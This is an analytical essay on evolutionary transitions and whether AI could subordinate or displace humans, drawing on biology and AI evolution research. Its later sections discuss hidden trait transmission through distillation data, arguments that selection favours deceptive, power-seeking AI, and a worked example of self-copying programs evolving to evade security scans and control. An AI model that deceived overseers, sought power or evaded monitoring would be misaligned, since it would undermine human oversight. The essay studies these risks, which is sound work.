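Rainey later developed a different scenario with the ecologist Michael Hochberg. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine a decentralised AI that coordinates human memory, decisions and behaviour, while humans supply reproduction, energy and bodies. They compare this to the complex cell, in which one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other to the mitochondria.

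They describe this AI as spread across the world and "nonreplicating", though probably able to modify its own code. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI systems already influence which partners people meet and which jobs they get, and people who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to manage without it.

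These are signs of dependence, not of joint reproduction. Everyone would share the same AI, so human–AI pairs would differ almost entirely because of the people in them. The worldwide system would also have no offspring. Selection could still favour people who got on well with the AI without combining the two into a new individual, much as it favoured people who could digest milk where dairying was common.

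Rainey and Hochberg also acknowledge that people made AI, whereas mitochondria and their hosts descend from lineages that were already reproducing separately before the complex cell arose. In this respect, they think AI is more like agriculture or language.

### Transitions that begin with a lineage's own products

Rainey (2026) has since argued, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, that a new individual can also start from within a lineage. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces something new and then incorporates it into its own reproduction. Most such products are never incorporated. Tools and language, for example, changed human evolution but remained dependent on people.

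A few products of a lineage become independent of it. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from one animal to another as living cells. Each began in one animal and became a separate lineage that has kept evolving long after that animal died. These cancers are good evidence that a lineage can produce a new replicator from its own parts. But they harm their hosts, so they are not examples of the union Rainey means. His closest examples come from microbes, in which cells that first exploited a group later became its means of reproduction.

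Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might form a unit. In the first, a lasting AI system shapes human evolution without reproducing, as in the scenario he developed with Hochberg. In the second, AI systems form evolving lineages of their own and then enter partnerships with people. In the third, children reliably inherit AI, as in his 2023 proposal. He concludes that only the partnership and inheritance routes could produce a composite that reproduces. A system that does not replicate would come close only if, for example, institutions let people have children solely together with a particular AI.

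The partnership route depends on whether AI can evolve separately from people. If AI did evolve separately, its lineages might have interests that conflicted with human ones, and Rainey expects partnerships would need some form of policing, as bee colonies do.

Rainey also suggests that businesses could become reproducing units. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new firm, which would recruit new people and work much like the old one. Competition would then favour firms whose copies did well. He expects such firms to select, train and keep people by how well they comply with the AI's decisions.

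The proposals meet the requirements to different degrees:

| Proposal | Do the units vary? | Do new units resemble their parents? | Do the human and AI parts reproduce together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copied from parent to child | Yes, if it adapts to its user | Only if the inherited part survives updates | Yes, while parents follow the rule |
| One worldwide AI | Mainly through differences between people | Only through ordinary human inheritance | No |
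| Partnership with evolving AI lineages | Yes | Only if families keep the same AI lineage | Possibly |
| Businesses built around a copied AI | Yes | Yes, through copied routines | No, because firms recruit people |

The business proposal requires the least change from present practice, because firms already copy software and hire staff. It also least resembles the relationship between a cell and its mitochondria. A cell passes its mitochondria to its daughter cells, so a line of mitochondria lasts only if the line of cells does. A firm can replace its employees, and its success does not depend on whether they have children. The people would be more like a resource the firm uses than a partner that reproduces with it.

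None of these proposals predicts that such an individual will emerge. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that Rainey's latest paper does not predict one. Interest in the idea is growing, however. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that a working group met in September 2026 to discuss whether the union of organisms is a useful model for people and AI. Google paid for part of the meeting, and the group has not yet published its position paper.

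### Would the combination have a mind of its own?

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a comment on Rainey and Hochberg, distinguishes evolving as an individual from thinking as one. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but have no shared mind, and the same could be true of a human–AI unit. A person and an AI could also come to think together without ever reproducing as a unit.

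Shi proposes five levels of integration:

1. A person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing how they normally think.
2. AI organises or retrieves information, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results. Shi considers this common today.
3. The person and the AI develop lasting routines in which each regularly responds to the other. Shi regards this as emerging.
4. Shared records make what the person and the AI do next depend on their history together. This is possible with AI agents that keep a memory.
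5. The person and the AI jointly maintain and revise memories of events, use them across many kinds of thinking, and connect them with the person's goals and values. Nobody has established that this occurs.

Evidence for the highest level would include the person and the AI influencing each other. For example, a person's recollection would alter the AI's record, and what the AI retrieved would measurably change what the person later remembered or inferred. Heavy use would not be enough, since someone can depend on a navigation app that plays no part in the rest of their thinking.

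People could lose influence well below that level. Shi warns that an error in an AI's lasting records may affect later decisions and even how people describe themselves. Shi proposes separating the storage of information from the authority to act on it, and letting people inspect, reject or delete what the AI has recorded.

### What being a part would mean for human influence

Human cells retain mitochondria because they need the energy mitochondria provide. But genes in the cell nucleus encode nearly all mitochondrial proteins and govern much of how mitochondria are copied, so mitochondria have little control over the cell. If people became parts of a larger unit in the same way, they could be numerous and indispensable but have little say in what it did, which would be a form of gradual disempowerment.

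Creating AI would not by itself keep humans in control. Rainey argues in a 2026 paper that selection on a composite does not depend on which partner came first, and that the controlling part need not be the biological one. Humans could end up, like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role". This follows only if selection acts on the composite. Even then, the argument does not establish which partner would gain control, and the cell is only one precedent.

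Hochberg is more relaxed, calling such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" in the Max Planck Institute's 2025 announcement. He reasons that earlier transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of life. That benefits the whole, but is little comfort to people who want to keep control of their institutions. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Rainey want people to steer toward cooperative integration while preserving human agency. But Rainey writes that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition in individuality, so there is no clear precedent for doing both.

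If Allen is right, mitochondria kept some local control because the nucleus cannot send a protein to one mitochondrion among hundreds. That limitation would probably not protect people, because a central AI system can already send different instructions to each person's phone.

People could also lose influence without becoming part of a new individual. A worldwide AI that never reproduced could make most of the decisions that govern human lives. Within a few years, a firm can hand decisions to an AI and dismiss the staff who made them, whereas selection on inherited human–AI pairs would take centuries.

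## What decided each older carrier's fate, and how much do the cases predict?

RNA, human genes and mitochondrial genomes have fared differently since newer carriers arrived, though forecasts of human displacement tend to treat the earlier transitions as a single pattern in which the new carrier replaces the old one. Comparing the three cases helps explain why some older carriers survive. Mitochondrial DNA differs from the other two because the nuclear genome that took over many of its genes is also made of DNA. It is still a useful case because many lineages have gone through the same process, so biologists can compare the results.

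| Older carrier (and newer one) | Still copied? | Still needed? | What governs its copying? | Able to copy itself outside the new system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA (DNA) | Yes, but not as a cell's permanent store of genes | Yes | DNA, for the RNA that cells make; RNA viruses keep their own sequences | No known natural RNA can |
| Human genes (culture) | Yes | Yes | Mainly genes and cells; culture affects how many copies there are and which variants spread | Probably, though people need some learned skills to survive |
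| Mitochondrial genomes (nuclear genome) | In most lineages | Yes, in most cells that use oxygen to release energy | Mostly nuclear genes | No |

Taken literally, the last column would read "no" throughout because, as Koonin points out, all replicators, including a cell's own genome, depend on cells for energy and building blocks. The useful question is whether the older carrier could continue without the newer one. Among natural RNAs, viroids come closest to doing so. According to *Viroids and Viroid-like Circular RNAs*, some of these RNAs catalyse certain steps of their own copying, but they still rely on host enzymes.

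Some lineages have lost their mitochondrial DNA entirely. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, predicted the mitochondrial proteins of 203 species, including members of five groups that had lost this DNA independently. The five groups differed in many ways but shared a core set of proteins that import other proteins, move small molecules and help to build iron–sulphur clusters.

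### Four conditions for survival

A condition explains why carriers survive only if it holds for the survivors and fails for the carriers that disappeared. Besides the RNA genomes of cells and the lost mitochondrial genomes, the carriers that disappeared include the nuclear genomes of some engulfed algae. Several groups of single-celled organisms acquired photosynthesis by engulfing an alga that already had chloroplasts. *The chromatin organization of a chlorarachniophyte nucleomorph genome* reports that the hosts' descendants usually kept the alga's chloroplast but lost its nucleus entirely.

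An older carrier is safest when it does work that the newer one cannot. RNA lost the role of storing a cell's genes to DNA, but DNA has never replaced the RNA in ribosomes. Culture contains no instructions for growing a liver. Most of the genes that remain in mitochondria encode proteins that are hard to supply from the nucleus or that may need local control.

A classic experiment shows that a genome can lose its genes when something else does their job. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* describes how Sol Spiegelman's group put the RNA genome of a virus in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. After a limited time they moved some of the RNA to a fresh tube, and they repeated this many times, which favoured the RNA that was copied fastest. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell or encode its own copying enzyme, so the virus's genes were useless. It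 eventually lost all its protein-coding genes and kept only the signals that the enzyme recognises.

This condition fits all the cases, partly because it is easy to apply in hindsight. The main evidence that DNA cannot do the ribosome's job is that it never has. Such an inability may also be temporary. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* needed mitochondria for a very long time before genes from other bacteria made them dispensable.

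A carrier might also survive if it is copied with the newer one, since each then benefits from the other's success. Koonin describes a model of primitive cells containing two kinds of replicator, one that helped the cell reproduce and one that only used up resources. When replicators multiplied faster than the cells divided, the useless ones spread and the cells containing them died out, leaving only cells with no replicators. When replicators were copied once per division, the cells with helpful replicators won. Division distributed the replicators at random, so some daughter cells received only helpful ones.

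Carriers that are copied together have less conflict, but one can still become redundant. Mitochondria pass to daughter cells along with the nucleus, yet five groups of organisms lost their mitochondrial DNA. The nuclei of engulfed algae also came to depend on their hosts' reproduction, and most disappeared. By contrast, human genes have survived alongside culture, even though much of culture spreads between people who are not parent and child.

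Third, an older part is protected when other things have come to depend on it. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) represent an organism as a network, with arrows from each part to the parts it affects. A part's generative entrenchment is the amount of the network downstream of it. Suppose a change to one part has a 90 per cent chance of leaving any given dependent part unharmed. With five dependent parts, the chance that all escape harm is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With fifty, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

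Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by changing one assumption in a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The original simulation had a population of 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections between them. Mutations rewired the connections at random, and every lost connection did equal harm. After 1,000 generations, about 45 per cent of the original connections had gone. Wimsatt and Schank made losing a connection more harmful if more genes lay downstream. About half the connections still disappeared, but nearly all of these had relatively few genes downstream.

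Ribosomal RNA is deeply entrenched, since a cell needs it to make proteins. But entrenchment blocks only changes that disturb the parts that depend on the entrenched one. Wimsatt and Schank expect entrenchment to be weaker where parts have duplicates or backups, or where a modular design makes them depend less on one another. A firm can replace a payroll system that its whole staff relies on by running the new system beside the old one until the results match. Many mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus in a similar way, with a copy in both places for a time. RNA genomes could also give way to DNA gradually, because the two follow the same pairing rules. A carrier that many other parts depend on can therefore still be replaced, provided that each small step leaves everything else working.

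Finally, an older form may have a niche that the newer one cannot fill. Bacteria capture light in two ways, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a form of vitamin A. Mills and colleagues describe modelling which suggests that both persist because one makes better use of the available light and the other of protein. RNA viruses also have a niche, as parasites of cells with DNA genomes.

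Mitochondria have no niche outside the cell, yet most have kept some genes, so a niche is not necessary for survival. A niche also protects only the lineage that occupies it. Red algae still live freely in the sea, but the nuclei of the red algae that other cells engulfed have disappeared in all but a few groups, such as the cryptophytes, which keep a remnant. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* describes the set of genes left in the cryptophyte remnant as more like a frozen accident than the set left in mitochondria. Some survivals may therefore be due to chance rather than to any general condition.

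Of the four conditions, the lack of a substitute best separates the carriers that survived from those that didn't. The possibility of gradual replacement helps explain how the losses could happen. Both conclusions are tentative, because the conditions come from the same cases used to test them.

None of the four conditions keeps an older carrier in control, and conditions that prevent its elimination can still leave it entirely subordinated. Ribosomal RNA, for example, has no substitute and is deeply entrenched, but cells copy it from DNA.

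### Carriers that may have left no trace

Survivorship bias occurs when cases are missing from a record because of how they ended. Suppose early life had used 20 carriers, ten disappeared, and only one of those ten left any evidence. Biologists would know of 11 carriers and one elimination, a rate of 9 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

Nobody knows whether RNA had predecessors. Clay crystals are a weak candidate. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* reports that experiments have not supported Cairns-Smith's clay theory, and that a published result that seemed to confirm it could not be replicated.

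Threose nucleic acid (TNA) resembles RNA, but its sugar has four carbon atoms instead of five. In *Selective Prebiotic Synthesis of α‐Threofuranosyl Cytidine by Photochemical Anomerization*, Colville and Powner (2021) made one of TNA's building blocks by a route that could have operated on the early Earth. Because the route uses chemical intermediates that also lead to RNA, Colville and Powner suggest that TNA and RNA may have existed side by side. In that case, TNA could have been RNA's competitor or partner rather than its ancestor.

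Peptide nucleic acid (PNA) carries bases on a protein-like backbone. *Pioneering role of RNA in the early evolution of life* notes that PNA is more stable than RNA and can pair with strands of RNA or DNA, which would have made it easier to pass information between them. Some cyanobacteria produce the compound that forms PNA's backbone, but *Approaching life in a test tube with prebiotic chemistry* reports no proof that they use it in heredity and says it is unclear whether PNA or any similar molecule was RNA's ancestor.

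Ma and colleagues argue that their simulation makes such an ancestor more plausible because it shows that a new genetic material can replace an established one. This is a reason to take an earlier takeover seriously, but a simulation of RNA and DNA cannot show that one happened.

Evidence of ancient events often disappears. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a bacterium roughly 100 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants did. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if these three species had lived and died out more than 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as evidence of a separate origin of photosynthetic structures. They also cite the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij,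 who found that innovations that seem to have happened only once tend to be very old, as one would expect if evidence of other examples had been lost.

Life's success has also removed some of the evidence. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life probably began, so biologists cannot study the first carriers by finding a place where life is starting again.

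The missing cases may also include new carriers that failed to take over, since these would have left no trace either. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, cells that switched to DNA too quickly could die out while RNA-based cells survived. If this happened often on the early Earth, the success rate of new carriers in the known cases is higher than the true rate.

The case of human genes has its own selection bias, because if culture had driven our species to extinction, nobody would be here to record it. The survival of human genes so far is therefore only weak evidence that culture was unlikely to destroy them.

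### Does coexistence make elimination unlikely?

Koonin observes that simpler and more complex forms of life coexist after a transition, which seems to be evidence that older carriers survive. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* supports this with an estimate that virus particles outnumber cells by ten to a hundred times in seawater, soil and animal guts. Some of the simplest replicators are still the most abundant, billions of years after cells evolved.

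But the older and newer forms that coexist belong to separate lineages, such as free-living bacteria and the relatives that became mitochondria. Across all lineages on Earth, older forms usually survive, but losses are more common among the lineages that changed.

Parts can also keep some independence inside the new unit. Koonin writes that a transition suppresses selection among the parts without eliminating it. For example, cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body, and all organisms contain stretches of DNA that can spread within the genome even when this harms the organism. But this independence gives the parts no control over the whole. It mostly causes damage, which organisms have evolved ways to contain.

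### Turning the cases into a probability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from very few observations. If an event occurred in *s* out of *n* cases, the estimated probability that it will occur in the next case is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every value of the underlying probability was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases, one in which the event occurred and one in which it did not.

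If none of the three older carriers counts as eliminated, the estimate for the next one is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent. After *n* cases with no eliminations, the chance that the underlying probability is below *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)^(*n* + 1). With *n* = 3, that chance is 95 per cent when *x* is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53. Three survivals are therefore compatible with an elimination risk near zero or near one half.

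Other ways of counting give very different estimates:

| Event counted | How the cases are coded | Events | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | RNA, human genes and mitochondrial genomes all survive | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Elimination | The same, plus one lost carrier before RNA | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Elimination | RNA counts as eliminated because it no longer stores a cell's genes | 1 of 3 | 40% |
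| Elimination | Mitochondrial genomes count as five losses and one survival | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| Subordination | RNA and mitochondrial genomes count, human genes do not | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Subordination | All three count | 3 of 3 | 80% |

Each row has some merit. The third follows Turney, who counts the RNA genome as eliminated. Counting mitochondrial genomes by lineage uses more of the evidence, but treating every lineage that kept its DNA as a single survival is arbitrary. Counting each surviving species separately would sharply lower the estimate.

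Even a single loss can be hard to classify. Biologists had proposed that the microbe *Skoliomonas litria*, like *Monocercomonoides*, had lost its mitochondria completely. But Chen and colleagues found that it still has genes for several typical mitochondrial proteins, and they think a tiny remnant of the mitochondria may survive.

Counting culture's partial influence over human genes as control raises the estimated probability of subordination from 60 to 80 per cent. If that influence is not counted, two of the three older carriers were subordinated, which is compatible with an underlying probability anywhere from about 19 to 93 per cent.

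Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer might estimate a man's chance of dying next year from the death rate among men of his age, among smokers or among cyclists. He belongs to all three groups, and each has a different death rate. The problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency, but the philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Calling the 20 per cent a personal estimate would therefore not settle which cases to count.

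Laplace's rule also requires the cases to be independent once the underlying probability is fixed, like tosses of the same bent coin, but these cases are linked. The DNA that took over from RNA is the same medium that carries human genes and now encodes most mitochondrial proteins. Human culture could not have evolved without complex cells, which depended on mitochondria. If the three cases counted as only one independent observation, the estimate for elimination would be 33 per cent, with an upper bound of 78 per cent.

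The three cases also don't belong to one population. RNA lost its main storage role to DNA, mitochondria lost genes to the larger nuclear genome, which is also made of DNA, and human genes have kept their storage role. A rate calculated from all three therefore doesn't describe any single process.

The cases have also unfolded over very different lengths of time. DNA took over from RNA billions of years ago, whereas culture has influenced human genes for at most a few million years, so it may be too early to count human genes as having survived. The losses of mitochondrial DNA show that an outcome that seems settled can change much later.

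The calculation is still a useful check on overconfidence. With no cases, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of elimination, and three survivals lower that only to 20 per cent. None of the codings in the table justifies near-certainty that an older carrier will be eliminated or that it will survive.

### Forecasting from the conditions

Looking for the properties that decide an outcome, as researchers have done for genes that stay in the mitochondrion, is a better way to forecast than counting past outcomes. Veeraragavan and colleagues report that a model fitted to mitochondria also predicts which genes stay in chloroplasts, even though the two organelles have separate origins.

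Johnston then tested two of the properties on seven partnerships between a host and a bacterium that had not been used in the earlier work. In each, he compared the bacterium's proteins with those of a relative, free-living where possible. The model predicted that the partner bacterium would have kept genes for proteins that repel water more strongly and whose amino acids have a lower pKa (a measure of how readily they give up protons). Of 14 comparisons, 13 came out as predicted. If each comparison were an independent toss of a fair coin, the chance of at least 13 successes would be

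(14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.0009

Two of the partnerships are so closely related that they might count as one, which would leave 11 successes in 12. That would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Johnston acknowledges that the other partnerships are not fully independent either, and that the model is less informative about young partnerships than about mitochondria and chloroplasts. Even for those two, its predicted ranking of genes is only moderately accurate, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 on genes outside the data used to fit it.

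Shared ancestry is still a problem for this approach, but a new partnership can prove the approach wrong. The approach can also distinguish between cases that a count would lump together. A mitochondrion is much more likely to lose its DNA in a cell that has stopped using oxygen than in a human muscle cell, so the overall rate of loss would be misleading for both.

The four conditions for survival are much less developed than Johnston's model. Biologists can calculate from a protein's sequence how strongly it repels water, but nobody has a comparable measure of how replaceable a carrier is. There are also too few takeovers to tell how much weight each condition deserves, so we cannot use the conditions to calculate a probability.

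The cases do show that an old carrier would be at greater risk of elimination if the new one could do more of its work, or if there were a way to replace it step by step. Evidence about either condition would improve the forecast more than a fourth or fifth ancient case would. For people, the relevant evidence would be about which kinds of work AI can take over and whether institutions can hand that work over one task at a time.

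## Does AI evolve as a carrier of its own?

The argument from past transitions assumes that AI is a new information carrier. AI would be a carrier of its own only if AI systems passed on variations that affected how widely they spread, and if human choices did not determine which systems spread.

### What do people copy when they copy AI?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text using billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of data, and users direct the model with written instructions called prompts. Developers also build agents, which combine a model with software tools and a memory to carry out long tasks. All these parts vary, and people copy some variants more than others.

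| Part | Where variants come from | How later versions inherit | What usually decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or merging two models | New models start from existing weights | Developers' tests and users' choices |
| Program code | Edits by people or AI | Programmers reuse earlier code | Tests and usefulness |
| Prompts | Rewriting or combining old prompts | Text carries over to the next version | Scores on a task |
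| Agent designs | Agents rewrite their own code | New agents start from archived ones | Scores on standard tests |
| Training data | Models generate new examples | Models trained on another model's output can pick up its traits | Developers' choice of data |

All five meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in how widely variants spread. AI varies mainly because people or other AI systems change it on purpose. Copying errors probably add little variation, because computers copy files almost perfectly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because some spread more than others but none mutate.

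Prompts are a simple example. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* describes an experiment in which researchers evolved a language model's prompts, without changing its weights, so that it could judge people's psychological maturity from how they finished sentences. The model rewrote and combined old prompts, and the researchers kept the ones that gave the best predictions. They stopped when ten generations in a row had brought less than 1 per cent improvement. The prompts evolved, but toward a goal that people had chosen, and they had no way to spread outside the experiment.

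An experimental system called the Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar with whole agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Successful agents become parents of later versions. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still set the programming tests and therefore decide what counts as success.

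AI can also search in an evolutionary way without itself evolving. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents at OpenAI took about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried many approaches and built on one another's best results. They accumulated mathematics this way without their own designs needing to change.

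### Can one model inherit another's traits?

Copying a file of weights is an obvious form of inheritance, but AI models can also inherit traits through distillation, the common practice of training new models on text that older models have written. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation can pass on traits that the text never mentions.

Researchers took a "teacher" model that preferred owls to other animals and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study later published in *Nature*, reports that number sequences could also transmit broadly misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers want.

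Abilities can pass from model to model in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a model to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and trained a copy of the original model on those answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. In a second version of the experiment, which changed only one kind of weight in both models, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. A control model, trained on answers from a model that had not learned to count, did not improve.

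This meets the definition of heredity, since the student resembles its own teacher more than it resembles other models. There also seems to be something like a species barrier. When the researchers trained a student from a different family of models on the same kind of data, it scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control. The barrier may not be complete, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs.

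The inheritance is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each teacher's trait raised the probability of every other trait in the student. Sometimes a related trait increased more than the teacher's own, so checking only for the teacher's trait could miss what the student had picked up.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to a popular, efficient training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra ones. *Beyond Owls* used this method, so its results don't test whether the effect occurs with other methods. Some of the original results came from OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so it is unclear whether they relied on the same method.

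It is also unclear what the student learns. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier experiments on preferences could not distinguish a student that had come to prefer owls from one that was merely more likely to bring them up, because every teacher preferred the thing it transmitted. Nature Asia reports that the traits in the *Nature* paper were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism is still unknown.

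If the effect occurs in ordinary training, people would still choose which models to copy, but they would have less control over what the new models inherit. A developer might choose a teacher model because it writes good code examples and unknowingly pass on another of its traits. Biologists call the genetic equivalent hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome.

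### Does competition favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) made the best-known case that AI evolution will harm people. He starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which he thinks AI systems will continue to meet. He argues that competing companies and governments will adopt whichever agents work best and hand over more decisions to them, because those that hold back will lose to rivals. He expects the agents that win to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

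In nature, altruism evolves only under particular conditions, such as when organisms help their relatives or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between people and far more capable AI systems. AI can also copy itself and change much faster than any organism, so harmful traits could evolve before people have time to respond.

"Selfish" has an unusual meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. This AI counts as selfish because people lose control, even if it doesn't want power and its developers are happy with it.

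Boudry and Friederich use "selfish" in a more ordinary sense, for an AI that has its own survival as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. An AI might never acquire such a goal and still displace people from decisions because firms found it useful, which would be enough for gradual disempowerment.

### Domestication as an alternative

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but say that dogs meet them too. In many breeds, people bred obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones, which made the dogs the opposite of selfish. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this definition, AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release.

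They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that rates how Darwinian evolution is along several dimensions. AI is a poor example of Darwinian evolution on most of them. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so inheritance is largely horizontal and lines of descent become tangled. New systems often differ from old ones by large, planned changes. Most importantly, variants are chosen by intelligent people who can look ahead.

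Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting what will evolve. Competition alone does not make the winners selfish, because that depends on which traits help them win. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them.

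Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft. A nuclear engineer can list the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI can cause harm in too many ways to list. Developers also do not fully understand how their models work. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about genes.

Domestication does not guarantee safety either. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control of their reproduction.

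Their strongest argument is that intelligent selection need not produce the same results as blind selection. They suggest that an AI able to improve itself would plan its own evolution instead of evolving by blind selection. This might prevent an animal-like drive for dominance from evolving, but human choices would no longer determine which versions spread. Such an AI would therefore be a carrier of its own by the test at the start of this section.

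### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as they do with livestock. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, and whatever copies best becomes common.

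They base their expectations for the ecosystem scenario partly on simulations. One of their main examples, described in The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and no person set them a goal. Some soon evolved into parasites, which saved effort by using their neighbours' copying instructions. The neighbours evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

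Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) began with random 32-byte programs, none of them designed to copy itself. Programs interacted in pairs, and those that solved a mathematical problem got to interact more often. Self-copying programs arose anyway and evolved the ability to solve the problems. This experiment combined the two scenarios, because a person chose the task while the copying evolved without a designer. Like Tierra, though, it was a closed world of programs much simpler than a language model.

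Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think the breeder scenario is less safe than the comparison with farm animals implies. Cattle breeders select for milk or meat, which doesn't make cattle better at escaping, but AI developers select for intelligence. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three warn that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that breeding has made animals easier to control, whereas more intelligent AI would be better at deceiving people and escaping.

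Boudry replies that chess programs have long surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that one kind of ability can grow without any desire to escape, but it is a weak test of the worry because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent's ability to write software and manage accounts could help it get around its overseers if it ever had a reason to.

The three also argue that imperfect control selects for resistance, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 self-copying programs can evade a security scan, and that the scan deletes 99 per cent of the rest. After one scan, 1 evader and about 10 others survive. If the survivors copy themselves back up to 1,000, and the evaders' copies can also evade the scan, about 90 will be evaders. After a second scan, about 91 per cent of the survivors will be evaders.

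The calculation holds only if the survivors can copy themselves. If a company finds a fault in its model and withdraws every copy, the fault does not multiply. The same imperfect test is therefore much more dangerous when AIs copy themselves than when people control the copying.

Many developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this already looks more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry answers that this is breeding by many breeders, which is how people produced most crops and dogs. He thinks that because the breeders have so many different goals, AI is less likely to evolve in any single direction, selfish or otherwise.

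Boudry is right that a criminal who selects a harmful AI is still a human selector, but this is "human control" only in a weak sense. Someone who watches AI-picked videos for five hours a day is not the breeder and may have very little control over the result.

### When the test is wrong

A breeder can also go wrong by selecting for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao analyse this with a simple mathematical model. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and individuals leave offspring only if they chose the action that suits it. The first state occurs with probability *p*, and each individual in a line chooses the matching action with probability *f*. The line grows fastest in the long run if *f* equals *p*. Any other value reduces its expected logarithmic growth per generation by

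*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, *R* is about 0.19, which makes growth about 18 per cent lower per generation than it could be.

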